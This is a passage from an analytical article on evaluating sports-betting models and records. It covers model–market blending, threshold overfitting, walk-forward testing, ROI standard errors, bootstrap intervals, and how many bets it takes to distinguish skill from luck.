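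Data Golf took the idea from William Benter, who ran a computerised horse-racing operation in Hong Kong. In *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (2008, first published in 1994), Benter describes how to combine a model with the probabilities implied by the public's betting, and reports positive results over five years. The results are stronger evidence than a simulation because the bets were real, but Benter reported them himself and they come from one exceptionally successful system.

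*Comparing the Effectiveness of One- and Two-Step Conditional Logit Models* (Sung and Johnson, 2007) explains Benter's procedure. The first step fits a model to information about the horses, jockeys and race conditions, without using the odds. Benter had found that the resulting probabilities differed consistently from how often horses at given odds won. The second step therefore takes the logarithms of the model's probability and the market's fair probability, multiplies each by its own weight, adds them, and converts the sums back into probabilities that total 100% in each race. The bettor estimates the two weights on a different set of races, because a model looks better on the races it was fitted to than on new ones, and using the same races would give the model too much weight.

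For the football match, this method gives nearly the same answer as a plain average. If the model's probabilities are 27% for the draw and 25% for the away win, weights of 0.8 on the market and 0.2 on the model again give a 43.3% probability of a home win.

Sung and Johnson compared the two-step method with a single model that takes the odds and the other information together. They used 1,675 races at Wolverhampton, in England, from 1995 to 2000. They fitted the single model to all 1,110 races before December 1998, but the two-step method had to split those races, with 555 for each step. They then tested both methods with Kelly stakes on the remaining 565 races, resetting the bankroll after each bet so that one late win could not dominate the result. Both made money, and the two-step method made substantially more, although its first step relied on variables that had been public since 1986.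 The two-step method is also more practical because the slow first step can run hours before the race and the second takes seconds once late odds are available.

A bettor who blends in this way no longer needs a large threshold. The blended probability allows for the model's errors, so a bet is worthwhile whenever that probability exceeds the price. Some margin still makes sense because the weight is an estimate.

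### Very large gaps

The value of a gap would be proportional to its size if error sizes were the same in every match, but models are more reliable in some matches than in others. Suppose that in one match out of twenty the model lacks an important fact, such as an injury to the goalkeeper, and its typical error is 12 points instead of 4. Large gaps will then come mostly from those matches, so they can be worth less than smaller ones. A 10-point gap is worth 1.8 points, a 15-point gap 1.1 and a 20-point gap 0.6. If the price is 2 points above fair, no plausible gap justifies a bet.

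The study by Milliner, White and Webber offers some evidence of this. They developed their rules on 194 English and Scottish matches from October 2007 and tested them on 63 matches from January 2008, betting only on away wins at odds from the bookmaker Ladbrokes. Their ratio rule required the model's probability to be at least 1.596 times the bookmaker's. It earned 67% on 29 bets in the first sample but roughly broke even on 13 bets in the second, with a profit of 80 pence on 13 pounds staked.

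Milliner and colleagues tested a second rule that worked the other way round, betting only when Ladbrokes' actual odds were close to the odds they had predicted. They based their predictions on newspaper ratings of the teams and the share of time each had spent in the lead in its last three games. The rule returned 34.8% on 28 bets in the first sample and 19.8% in the second. They concluded that it was best to avoid big discrepancies, contrary to the usual value-betting advice.

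That conclusion needs much more data. The paper does not give the number of test bets for the second rule, but at the same rate as before it would be about nine. One away win at long odds could have reversed the comparison. Constantinou's much larger simulation suggests the opposite. Its bets with an edge of at least 14 points returned 20.6% at average odds, though there were only 143 of them. A very large gap is still worth checking before betting on it, because the cause is often a late injury or a mistyped price.

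### Thresholds chosen from past profits

Many bettors skip the estimation of errors and simply use whichever threshold earned the most on past matches. Constantinou shows how badly this can mislead, by testing every whole-number threshold on 13 Premier League seasons, from 2006–07 to 2018–19. The table gives some of the results for one-unit bets on home wins, draws and away wins:

| Threshold | Bets at average odds | ROI | Bets at best odds | ROI |
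|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4,334 | −9.0% | 4,938 | −1.2% |
| 5 points | 1,699 | −2.8% | 2,553 | +2.6% |
| 8 points | 814 | +5.5% | 1,345 | +7.4% |
| 9 points | 612 | +2.4% | 1,049 | +16.9% |
| 11 points | 320 | −1.5% | 608 | +7.3% |
| 14 points | 143 | +20.6% | 241 | +12.2% |
| 18 points | 37 | +23.6% | 76 | +18.3% |
| 20 points | 19 | −9.4% | 34 | +13.6% |

Low thresholds did worst, as the selection effect predicts, and returns improved as the threshold rose, but the figures become erratic past 8 points. At the best odds, subtracting one row from the next shows that the 296 bets with edges between 8 and 9 points lost 26%, while the 242 bets with edges between 9 and 10 points gained 32%. There is no sensible reason for a model to do so much worse at 8.5 points than at 9.5. Total profit at the best odds peaked at a threshold of 9 mainly because that cut-off happened to exclude the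 losing group and keep the winning one.

The best threshold also changed from season to season. Among thresholds that produced at least 30 bets in a season, the one with the highest return at average odds was 3 points in 2008–09, 10 in 2010–11, zero in 2011–12 and 13 in 2018–19. The model's forecasting accuracy barely changed over the same period, so you can probably learn little about the model from these shifts. In two of the seasons, even the best threshold lost money.

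Choosing the most profitable threshold for each season after the fact made 178 units at average odds, a return of 13.0%. The best single threshold for the whole period, 8 points, made 45 units. Constantinou warns that the first figure is not a realistic expectation, because nobody could have known each season's best threshold in advance, and says that many studies make this mistake by tuning on one season. The 45 units are also too high to expect, since 8 points was the best of 21 thresholds.

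For each sport, *Beating the House* chose the limits on expected value and win probability that maximised total return on the same games it used to report its returns. Its simpler model earned 3.1% on 4,730 bets across five American leagues when it bet on every positive expected value, and 9.6% on 3,155 bets after tuning. College football went from a loss of 2.5% to a gain of 7.3%.

Tuning like this can only improve the reported result, as the paper acknowledges, so the improvement is no evidence that the settings will work on new games. The chosen values also look unstable. The paper compares two ways of averaging the casinos' point spreads into a win probability, and for college football the best minimum expected value was 8.3% with one and 1.0% with the other. If there were a real boundary between good and bad bets, two such similar models should have given similar thresholds.

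The paper supports its results with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the original games at random, with some games repeated and others left out. It found the best settings for each of 10,000 samples, and the resulting returns were reliably above zero. But the best of many settings will usually show a profit in any sample, even one from a market where no rule has an edge, so each search repeats the optimizer's curse. A fair test would have chosen the settings on some of the games and measured the return on the rest.

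### Walk-forward testing

Walk-forward testing does this in date order. The bettor chooses the model and the threshold using only past matches, applies them to the next period, then repeats the process for the period after that. With six seasons of data, for example, the bettor could set the threshold for the fourth season using the first three, for the fifth using the first four, and for the sixth using the first five. Only the bets in the last three seasons count towards the result. This simulates what a bettor could have done at the time, and the record will be worse if the best threshold keeps changing.

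Date order matters for the model as well as the threshold. Constantinou's team ratings used only earlier matches, but the part of the model that converts them into shots and goals was trained on all the available seasons, leaving out only the match being predicted. A forecast for 2010 could therefore draw on matches from 2018. Constantinou argues that the relationship between shots and goals is stable, and notes that the model was just as accurate in three early seasons outside its training data. This defence is reasonable, but a walk-forward test, which trains only on earlier matches, would have avoided the problem.

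In *Machine Learning in Football Betting*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University in Denmark, Allerød and Bargisen (2025) simulated bets on Europe's five biggest football leagues on the Betfair exchange, where customers bet against each other. Their model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and they retrained it every month on the previous year of matches. They left a one-day gap between the training and test periods, a step called purging, so that no information could leak from one to the other. They developed the strategy on seasons up to 2022–23, excluding 2020–21 because of the pandemic, and validated it on 2023–24. They kept 2024–25 for a final test that they meant to look at only once.

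Betting whenever the expected value was positive lost between 8% and 14% of the bankroll a year with small Kelly stakes, depending on how the model used the exchange odds. A second staking method, which balances expected profit against risk across all the available bets, still lost 6% a year. The strategies became profitable only after Allerød and Bargisen added a filter requiring the model's probability to be 25 percentage points above the probability implied by the odds. With this filter and the second staking method, the bankroll grew by 3.71% a year over the whole period.

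A threshold of 25 points would exclude practically every bet for most models, but this one had a training objective that rewarded it for disagreeing with the market. The number therefore means nothing for anyone else's model. (The thesis sometimes describes the filter as 25% instead of 25 points, which would be a much weaker rule.)

The 3.71% combines all three periods, including the years used to select the filter. In a bootstrap of the version with Kelly stakes, which grew by 2.95% a year, about 20% of the resampled histories ended with a loss after eight years. Removing the 1% of bets with the biggest payoffs turned the actual history into a slight loss.

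Allerød and Bargisen noticed that most of the profit came from odds below 2.00, so they also tried betting only on those. Growth rose to 6.2% a year and the bankroll climbed almost in a straight line through the validation season, but the rule lost a significant amount in the final season, 2024–25. They suspected overfitting, meaning that the rule had fitted chance patterns in the past data, and went back to the simpler version. Raising the limit to 2.50 would have made the final season profitable, but they note that choosing it for that reason would have defeated the purpose of testing on that season.

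Walk-forward testing did not prevent this, because they could rerun the whole procedure with new filters until the results looked good. Each rerun weakens the results as evidence, even if no individual forecast uses later data. A season held back for a final test works only once. If the bettor changes the rule in response to the result, a fair test of the new rule needs matches that have not yet been played.

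### Fewer bets to judge

A higher threshold should raise the average true edge, but it leaves fewer bets with which to check whether it has. In Constantinou's simulation at average odds, raising the threshold from zero to 8 points cut the number of bets from about 330 a season to 63. At 18 points there were fewer than three a season, so the 23.6% return is based on 12 winning bets in 13 years. The Aalborg filter reduced betting from more than one bet per match to about one bet in every five matches.

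Past returns are a particularly poor way to choose between high thresholds, because the highest thresholds have the fewest bets, and a few bets can produce an extreme return by luck in either direction. Choosing the threshold with the best ROI therefore tends to favour the highest ones. Choosing the one with the highest total profit is somewhat safer, because a few lucky bets cannot add much to the total. Milliner and colleagues chose their limits by total profit for this reason, but their 67% return still almost disappeared on new matches.

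The bettor can avoid part of the trade-off by recording *p*, the fair probability and the result for every match the model covers, whether or not it leads to a bet. All these matches help to estimate the weight to give the model, and that weight and the price determine the threshold. A bettor who places 60 bets in a Premier League season then has evidence from 380 matches for setting the threshold.

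## Reading edge, win rate and return over a short period

Suppose a bettor stakes one unit on each of 60 bets at odds of 2.10 and wins 34 of them, and the model's probabilities average 52%. The average edge is 4.4 percentage points, the win rate is 56.7% and the return on investment (ROI) is 19%. A bettor with no skill would do at least this well about one time in ten.

### Average edge

The average edge is the mean of *p* − *q* over the bets placed. The bettor can calculate it before the matches start, so it would still be 4.4 points if all 60 bets had lost. A forecaster who added 5 points to every probability would place more bets and record a larger average edge without knowing any more about football.

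With flat stakes, the average of *p* × *o* − 1 is the ROI to expect if the model is right, which here is 0.52 × 2.10 − 1, or 9.2%. The model predicted about 31 wins from the 60 bets, and the bettor needed between 28 and 29 to break even. The bettor won 34, a result roughly twice as likely if each bet had a 52% chance of winning than if each had the break-even chance. This is weak evidence for the model. Someone who thought beforehand that the odds against a real edge were ten to one should now put them at about five to one.

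Stated edges also tend to be too high because the rule selects bets whose probability the model overestimates. A rising average edge can mean that the model is getting worse. For example, if the model isn't updated for a month of injuries and transfers, its probabilities drift away from the market's and the logged edges grow.

### Win rate

The win rate is the share of bets won, and it has to be compared with the break-even rate at the odds taken. At odds of 2.10 the break-even rate is 47.6%, so a win rate of 56.7% is 9 percentage points above it. The same win rate would lose money at odds of 1.70, because the break-even rate there is 58.8%.

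*The Statistical Profitability of Social Media Sports Betting Influencers* (Makinde, Onasanya and Adelakun, 2026) tracked 5,467 bets that three popular Nigerian tipsters posted before the events started. The tipsters won 6%, 10% and 24% of their bets, mostly at long odds, and lost 26.6%, 20.8% and 9.3% of the money they staked. A reader couldn't infer these losses from the win rates alone, since a 24% win rate would be profitable at odds of 5.00.

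The win rate also depends on how a record counts refunds and partial payouts. Makinde and colleagues counted a bet as won only if it paid back more than the stake, and they excluded voided bets. A seller who counts refunds as wins can raise the win rate without earning anything. The simplest treatment is to leave fully refunded bets out of both the wins and the total.

When the odds vary, the break-even win rate is the average of the implied probabilities, not one divided by the average odds. Suppose a bettor stakes one unit on each of 100 bets, 50 at odds of 1.25 and 50 at 5.00. The implied probabilities are 80% and 20%, so the break-even rate is 50%, whereas dividing one by the average odds of 3.125 gives 32%. A bettor can still lose money with a win rate above break-even. If 45 of the bets at 1.25 win and 7 of those at 5.00 win, the win rate is 52%, but the bettor gets back only 91.25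 units, because the extra wins were on favourites, which pay little, and the shortfall was on outsiders. With mixed odds, the win rate is a rough check, and the ROI is needed to tell whether the bets made money.

If the true chance of winning is *P*, the win rate over *n* bets varies by chance with a standard error of √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*). Baseball analysts use the same formula to separate luck from talent. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014) recounts that it gives a standard deviation of 0.039 for an average team's winning percentage over a 162-game season, while the actual spread between teams is 0.070. For the 60 bets, the standard error is 6.4 percentage points, so the bettor finished 1.4 standard errors above break-even.

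In small samples, a bettor's win rate often differs from the true probability by several percentage points. A fair coin gives at least 55 heads in 100 flips 18.4% of the time, according to *Are You Good or Just Up?*, a post by a prediction-market trader. At even money, a true 55% win rate would give a 10% ROI, which is a very large edge. According to Footballguys' *Odds and Ends*, a column on American football, someone who picks winners half the time at −110 has about a 22% chance of making a profit over the 272 games of a regular season, which takes 143 wins.

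### Return on investment

ROI is total profit divided by total amount staked. The 34 wins earned 1.10 units each and the 26 losses lost one unit each, for a profit of 11.4 units on 60 staked, or 19%. Dividing the profit by the starting bankroll instead usually gives a larger number. If the bettor started with 20 units, the same bets increased the bankroll by 57%. The women's tennis study that Clegg and Cartlidge re-ran had originally reported a profit of 17% of the money staked, or 124% of the bankroll, all of which came from one wrongly recorded price.

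Of the three figures, only ROI measures what the bettor earned. Its weakness is noise, and the size of the noise follows from the odds. A one-unit bet returns *o* − 1 with probability *P* and −1 otherwise. The two results are *o* units apart, so the standard deviation of the profit is *o* × √(*P*(1 − *P*)). At a fair price, *P* is 1/*o*, and the expression simplifies to √(*o* − 1). That is 1 unit at odds of 2.00 and 3 units at odds of 10.00. The standard error of the ROI is this figure divided by the square root of the number of bets:

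| Odds | Standard deviation per unit staked | Standard error after 100 bets | After 1,000 bets | After 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 2.00 | 1 | 10.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 5.00 | 2 | 20.0 points | 6.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 10.00 | 3 | 30.0 points | 9.5 points | 3.0 points |

As a bettor places more bets, the swings in money get larger but the swings in ROI get smaller. Thorp, in *Standard Deviation (Repeated Trials)*, puts the typical deviation at about $10 after 100 fair one-dollar bets at even money, which is 10% of the total staked. After 10,000 such bets it's about $100, or 1% of the total staked.

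At odds of 2.10 the standard deviation per bet is √1.10, or 1.05 units. Dividing by √60 gives a standard error of 13.5 points, so an approximate 95% interval for the true ROI is 19% plus or minus 26.5 points, or −7% to +45%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ROI in about 95% of records. This one includes both a 5% loss, which many unskilled bettors can expect, and an edge far larger than any professional claims. Quadrupling the record to 240 bets would halve the interval's width.

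An exact calculation gives much the same answer. If every bet had the break-even chance of 47.6%, the bettor would win 34 or more about 10% of the time. The probability that the bettor has no edge is a different figure, because it also depends on how rare real edges are. Each win contributed 3.5 points of ROI, so if six of the 34 wins had been losses, the ROI would have been −2%. Late goals or refereeing decisions could easily have changed six results.

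Break-even also overstates what a bettor with no skill can expect, because random bets lose the bookmaker's margin on average. If that loss is 3% at these odds, the chance of 34 wins falls from 10% to about 7%. Kaunitz and colleagues made $2,086 from 672 bets of $50, 407 of them on paper and the rest with real money. When they compared this record with random betting, random bets did at least as well one time in eleven.

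Noise can also make a good strategy look disappointing. *A view from the Pinnacle*, a post about the bookmaker Pinnacle, describes almost 7,000 bets with an expected ROI of 4.2%, calculated from Pinnacle's closing odds, and an actual ROI of less than half that. The post suggests that Pinnacle's odds may have become less accurate but doesn't rule out luck. At odds between 2.00 and 3.00, the standard error over 7,000 bets is between 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points, so a shortfall of about 2 points is not very surprising.

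A positive ROI also doesn't show that the model forecasts well. In *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, Wunderlich and Memmert (2020) used theory, simulation and data from three sports to show that a model no more accurate than the market can still produce positive returns, either by chance or systematically. They consider returns an adequate measure of profitability but a poor measure of accuracy.

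### Losing bettors ahead, skilled bettors behind

After 100 bets at even odds, a bettor with a true ROI of −5% has an expected return only half a standard error below break-even. About 31% of such bettors will be ahead at that point, and 6% after 1,000 bets. The table gives these chances at two sets of odds, counting an exact tie as half a success, and the chance that a skilled bettor with a true ROI of +5% is behind.

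| | After 100 bets | After 1,000 bets | After 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ROI −5%, odds 2.00: chance of being ahead | 31% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| True ROI −5%, odds 10.00: chance of being ahead | 41% | 29% | 4% |
| True ROI +5%, odds 2.00: chance of being behind | 31% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| True ROI +5%, odds 10.00: chance of being behind | 45% | 31% | 5% |

Roulette shows a similar pattern with a known disadvantage. Bets on red or black lose 2.7% on average on a single-zero wheel. GetGamblingFacts' *Short Term Volatility versus Long Term Predictability* reports that fewer than one in five players are still ahead after 1,000 spins, and fewer than one in 100 after 10,000. Because the wheel's odds are known, people don't attribute the early winners' results to skill, but in sports betting the true chances are hidden and the same luck is easy to mistake for ability.

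Even a skilled bettor can have losing runs long enough to cause doubt. Someone who wins 52.5% of bets at even odds, an ROI of 5%, has a 74% chance of losing eight or more in a row in 1,000 bets. At odds of 10.00 and the same ROI, the chance of losing at least 40 in a row is 70%. With a true ROI of 5%, the bettor in the 60-bet example would have lost money 35% of the time, so a losing record of that length is poor evidence against skill too.

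Long odds also increase a skilled bettor's risk of running out of money. Whelan (2025) studied gamblers who keep betting until they go broke or reach a target, and found that when two games have the same positive expected return, the one with the larger payoffs has the higher risk of ruin. Suppose a bettor starts with 20 units and keeps staking one unit at a time, with no target, at a true ROI of 5%. The chance of going broke is 14% at odds of 2.00 and 80% at odds of 10.00. A skilled bettor who backs outsiders therefore needs a much larger bankroll relative to the stake, or may go broke before building a record.

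### Why 60 bets can count as 20

These standard errors assume equal stakes and unrelated results. Many real records meet neither assumption, so they contain less evidence than the number of bets suggests.

When stakes are unequal, a few large bets can account for most of the variance in total profit, because the variance of a bet's profit grows with the square of its stake. At similar odds, the effective number of bets is the square of the total stake divided by the sum of the squared stakes. If the bettor had staked one unit on 50 of the 60 bets and ten units on the other ten, the stakes would add up to 150 and their squares to 1,050. The effective number of bets would be 150²/1,050, or about 21, and the standard error of the ROI would rise from 13.5 points to 22.7. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they weight respondents unequally.

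When the odds differ as well, the bettor can calculate the standard error directly from the log as √(Σ*s*²(*o* − 1)) / Σ*s*, where *s* is the stake on each bet and *o* is its odds. Among the three Kelly bets in the earlier table, the outsider at 10.00 receives about a seventh of the money staked but contributes about half of the variance.

It helps to calculate the ROI again with every bet set to one unit. The tipsters that Makinde and colleagues studied lost 25% of what they staked, but a follower who put the same amount on every tip would have lost 38%. Their median stake was $300 and their largest was $80,349, so the largest bet counted as much in the total as 268 median bets. If a record is profitable at the bettor's own stakes but not at flat stakes, the profit came from luck on a few large bets or from skill in sizing them, and a short record isn't enough to tell which.

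Several bets on one event cause a similar problem. A bettor who backs the home team to win, to win by two goals and to lead at half-time has made three bets, but one good performance can win all of them. If each event has *m* bets and the correlation between their profits is ρ, the variance is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for unrelated bets. With three bets on each of 20 matches and a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles, and the 60 bets give only as much information as 30 unrelated ones. If the three always won or lost together, the 60 bets would give as much information as 20, and the standard error would be 23 points. The same bet placed at three bookmakers counts as one bet with a larger stake.

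Prediction markets make these links easy to miss, because related contracts can settle months apart. *Are You Good or Just Up?* gives the example of a trader who backs the same candidate to win a party's nomination and then the presidency. Other links make the ROI less noisy than the formula for unrelated bets suggests. For example, bets on the home win and the away win of one match can't both succeed, so their profits offset each other.

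A few wins at long odds can also account for all of a record's profit. In a different set of 60 one-unit bets, 50 are at odds of 2.00 with 24 wins, and ten are at 12.00 with two wins. The payouts are 48 and 24 units, so the ROI is +20%, about the same as in the first record. If one of the two long-odds winners had lost, the ROI would be zero, and if both had lost, it would be −20%. The win rate of 43.3% is barely above the average break-even rate of 43.1%, a warning sign that the profit may depend on a few long-odds wins. By the formula above, the standard error is 21 points, about the same as for 25 bets at 2.10.

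### Bootstrap resampling

The bootstrap handles all of these complications with one procedure. It estimates how much a result could vary by drawing new records from the actual one. For a betting log, the steps are:

1. Group the bets by event, so that all the bets on one match stay together.
2. Draw as many events as the log contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
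3. Calculate total profit divided by total amount staked for the new record.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 ROIs is the bootstrap standard error. The range from the 250th to the 9,750th is a 95% interval, called the percentile interval. For the first record, this interval is close to the −7% to +45% calculated above, because the bets all have the same odds and stakes. For the second, with its two wins at 12.00, it runs from about −30% to +80%. It is wider than the 21-point standard error suggests because the bettor won two long-odds bets when the prices implied an average of less than one. About 13% of the resampled records contain neither of those wins.

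The first step groups bets by match because resampling individual bets would treat three bets on one match as three independent pieces of evidence. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the general rule that resampling should copy the way the data arose. If results are linked over a whole race meeting or election night, the bettor should therefore resample whole meetings or nights.

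Allowing for correlation between results can change a conclusion considerably, as a study of fund managers shows. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New evidence on mutual fund performance*, applied two bootstraps to managers of British equity funds. The one that preserved the correlation between the funds' returns gave wider intervals than the one that did not. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck when judged by the narrower intervals, and all of them failed when judged by the wider ones.

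The percentile interval is too narrow in small samples. With 20 independent events it is about 9% too narrow, even if profits follow a normal distribution. Skewness is a bigger problem, and bets at long odds are very skewed because they combine many small losses with a few large wins. Hesterberg found that for the exponential, a moderately skewed distribution, the usual intervals based on a standard error needed about 5,000 observations to be reasonably accurate, and the percentile interval needed about 2,400. Bets at 10.00 are more skewed than that, and the formula behind the 5,000 figure implies about 8,000 bets for the standard interval.

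Hesterberg's preferred alternative, the bootstrap t, needed only about 100 observations. It measures how far each resampled record's ROI is from the actual ROI, in units of the resampled record's own standard error, and uses the spread of those distances to set the interval. It can break down at long odds, because a resampled record with no wins has a standard error of zero.

No form of the bootstrap can add wins that aren't in the record. Ten fair bets at 12.00 all lose 42% of the time. If that had happened in the second record, every resample would have included ten or so certain losses, and the interval would have been much too narrow and too low. In that case the bettor can work from the prices instead of the results, by simulating each bet with its fair probability of winning and counting how often the simulated ROI is at least as high as the real one. Clegg and Cartlidge did something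 similar, running 100,000 simulated trials of random bets on the matches in their data.

The bootstrap also doesn't correct for how the bets were chosen, so if the bettor picked the threshold that earned the most on them, the interval will still be too high.

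## How many bets it takes to tell skill from luck

The record of 34 wins from 60 bets at odds of 2.10 was too short to separate skill from luck. Calculating the required length with a hypothesis test usually gives thousands of bets for realistic edges.

### Setting up the test

The tester starts with a null hypothesis, the explanation they are trying to rule out. In betting, this is usually that the bettor only breaks even in the long run. The alternative is a stated true ROI, such as 5%. Before looking at the results, the tester sets a pass mark, an ROI that a break-even bettor would rarely reach by luck.

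A bettor with no edge may pass the test through luck, which is a false positive. The pass mark conventionally limits the chance of this to 5%. A skilled bettor may also fail through bad luck. The power of the test is the chance that a bettor who really has the stated ROI will pass, and 80% is a common target. The tests in this section are one-sided, meaning that only unusually good results count against the null hypothesis.

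With 60 bets at 2.10, the pass mark is 36 wins, because a break-even bettor wins 36 or more about 4% of the time and 35 or more about 6%. The 34 wins therefore fail. But the test had little chance of detecting an edge, because even if the model's 52% was right, the bettor would have reached 36 wins only 13% of the time. With so few bets, any passing record would also exaggerate a realistic edge, since even 36 wins is an ROI of 26%, almost three times the 9.2% that the model predicted.

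The chance of passing a test for skill also depends on the null hypothesis. *Testing for dice control at craps* (Ethier, 2025) considers players who claim to influence dice by arranging and throwing them carefully. The basic bet in craps pays even money and loses 1.4% on average with fair dice. A shooter who does better than −1.4% has some control, but must do better than zero to profit. In Ethier's calculations, a shooter with a true advantage of 5% who makes about 2,600 bets has a 95% chance of passing a test against −1.4% and an 82% chance of passing one against zero.

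The same applies to sports betting. Someone who loses 1% where random picks lose 4% has skill, but following their tips would still lose money. A test of whether to back a bettor should therefore use break-even as its null hypothesis, while a test of whether a forecaster has any skill should use the expected loss from the margin.

### The sample-size formula

After *n* bets at odds *o*, the standard error of the ROI is about √(*o* − 1)/√*n*. A break-even bettor's ROI is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero 5% of the time, so that is the pass mark. A bettor with a true ROI of *r* passes 80% of the time if *r* is another 0.84 standard errors above the mark. The true ROI therefore has to equal about 2.49 standard errors, and solving for the number of bets gives:

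*n* = 6.2 × (*o* − 1) / *r*²

| Odds | True ROI 10% | True ROI 5% | True ROI 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 620 | 2,500 | 15,500 |
| 3.00 | 1,240 | 4,900 | 31,000 |
| 5.00 | 2,500 | 9,900 | 62,000 |
| 10.00 | 5,600 | 22,000 | 139,000 |

Halving the ROI quadruples the number of bets needed, because the formula squares the ROI. Raising the power to 90% changes the 6.2 to 8.6. If the null hypothesis is a loss instead of break-even, *r* becomes the difference between the bettor's ROI and the null's. For example, telling a bettor with a 5% ROI from one with a −4% ROI takes about 760 bets at even odds.

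These numbers are hard to reach in practice. *Are You Good or Just Up?* calculates that someone who wins 55% of even-money bets needs 617 of them for 80% power, which takes over five years at ten bets a month. It adds that the market will have changed by then, and that a trader may be good at politics but terrible at culture or science. Constantinou's rule with an 8-point threshold placed about 63 bets a season at average odds, so even 2,500 bets would take about 40 seasons. The formula assumes independent bets with equal stakes, so a record with several bets on each match needs more bets.

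### Why horse racing needs more than 10,000 bets

Browne, Rockloff and colleagues (2015), in *Delusions of Expertise*, arrived at a much higher number for Australian horse racing. They concluded that, after adjusting for the operator's cut, a gambler would need over 10,000 bets with returns above 9% to qualify as an expert at the 5% level. The estimate came from simulating a gambler who bets $1 on a random horse in each of 211 weekend races, in a pool that paid back about 85 cents per dollar after the operator's cut. They repeated the simulation many times to see how far luck could move a gambler's ROI from its average.

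Most of the difference from the table comes from the odds. A gambler who picks at random backs a horse at very long odds as often as the favourite, so the ROI varies widely by chance. A pass mark of 9 points after 10,000 bets implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 units per bet, which corresponds to odds of about 31. This treats the 9% as the gambler's margin over a random player. If it meant a 9% profit, the margin would be 24 points and the implied odds would be over 200, which is far too long for randomly chosen horses.

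Someone who backs horses at around 5.00 therefore has a much lower pass mark. The standard deviation at those odds is 2 units, so after 10,000 bets the pass mark is about 3.3 points above the expected loss. Browne and colleagues acknowledge that a random player modelled on the starting odds would generally be a more sensitive benchmark. Their spread also depends on a few big upsets among only 211 races.

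Their figure of 10,000 bets is too low in another respect. A gambler whose true advantage over random play is exactly 9 points has only a 50% chance of beating a 9-point pass mark, and an 80% chance of detecting that advantage would take about 23,000 bets. Even a proven expert could be losing money, because the advantage has to exceed 15 points to cover the operator's cut. Medical Xpress (2014) reported the researchers' view that false beliefs in one's own expertise are likely to be most common among serious gamblers who track their results. Few of these gamblers' records are anywhere near 10,000 bets long.

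### The probability that a winning bettor has skill

The chance that a bettor who passes a 5% test has skill depends on how common skill is, so it isn't simply 95%. Suppose 5% of bettors have a true ROI of +5%, the rest have a true ROI of −4%, and everyone places 100 bets at near-even odds. If the null hypothesis is an ROI of −4%, a bettor needs an ROI of 12.4% to pass. Out of 1,000 bettors, about 11 of the 50 skilled ones and about 48 of the 950 others pass, so fewer than one in five of those who pass have skill.

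Bayes' rule gives the probability that a bettor with a particular record is skilled. The standard error after 100 bets is 10 points, so an ROI of +15% is 1 standard error above what a skilled bettor expects and 1.9 above what an unskilled bettor expects. Under the normal curve, that result is 3.7 times as likely for a skilled bettor as for an unskilled one. If the odds of skill were 1 to 19 before the bets, they are now 3.7 to 19, which is a probability of 16%.

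An ROI of +5% over 1,000 bets is much stronger evidence of skill, although it looks less impressive. The standard error is 3.2 points, so this result matches a skilled bettor's expected ROI and is 2.8 standard errors above the others' expected ROI. A skilled bettor is 57 times as likely as the others to get this result, which raises the probability of skill to 75%.

The next table repeats the calculation for different shares of skilled bettors and includes the 60-bet record:

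| Record | 1% skilled | 5% skilled | 20% skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| +19% over 60 bets at 2.10 | 2% | 12% | 38% |
| +15% over 100 bets at near-even odds | 4% | 16% | 48% |
| +5% over 1,000 bets at near-even odds | 37% | 75% | 93% |

If 5% of bettors are skilled, a 95% probability that a particular bettor is skilled requires about 1,450 bets with an ROI of 5%, or 83 wins in the first 100 even-money bets.

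The results are just as sensitive to the other bettors' average loss. If that loss is 1% instead of 4%, perhaps because they shop around for the best odds, a bettor with the +5% record over 1,000 bets has only a 24% chance of being skilled. A bettor who breaks even on average fits neither group, so a fuller calculation would use a range of true ROIs.

### Estimating how common skill is

Polymarket offers some of the best data on this because its trades are on a public blockchain. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports that about 3% of 1.7 million accounts earned profits persistently from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes the method. Gomez-Cram's team kept each account's events, prices, bet sizes and timing, but randomized whether it bought or sold, and repeated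 this 10,000 times. An account counted as skilled if its real profit was in the top 5% of the simulated results. By this measure, 3.14% of accounts were skilled, and another 29% made money without passing the test.

The 3.14% alone is weak evidence of skill, since luck can put up to 5% of unskilled accounts in the top 5%. The persistence of the results is more convincing, because 44% of the accounts that passed the test on one part of the events also passed on the rest, compared with the 5% or so that luck would explain. But Nechepurenko notes that Polymarket combines sports, politics and crypto, so the overall share may be wrong for any one of them. The test also can't distinguish better judgement from inside information.

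*Whether Is Not When* (2026) tries to estimate how many accounts had skill after allowing for luck. It covers Polymarket contracts on geopolitical events, such as military strikes, where traders can bet on the same event happening by different dates. It separates the profit from predicting whether an event would happen from the profit from predicting when. Of 71,133 accounts that bet on at least five such events, 5.0% passed a test of skill at predicting whether, using a 5% significance level. Luck alone would produce about that many passes, so the paper estimates that almost none of the accounts had this skill.

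Skill at timing was more common. Of 13,241 accounts, 7.8% passed, giving an estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% had real skill. For accounts that had bet on at least ten events, the estimate was 7.0% to 10.7%. Of the accounts that passed on the earlier half of the events, 22.5% passed again on the later half, compared with 9.0% of the others.

Before looking at a bettor's record, one can therefore reasonably assume that anywhere from zero to about 10% of bettors are skilled. Assuming a much higher share needs a special argument, and concentrated profits are not enough. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits, but they warn that the modest persistence in monthly results may come from sample selection instead of skill. A record chosen because it looked good needs a further correction.

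### A good reason for the edge

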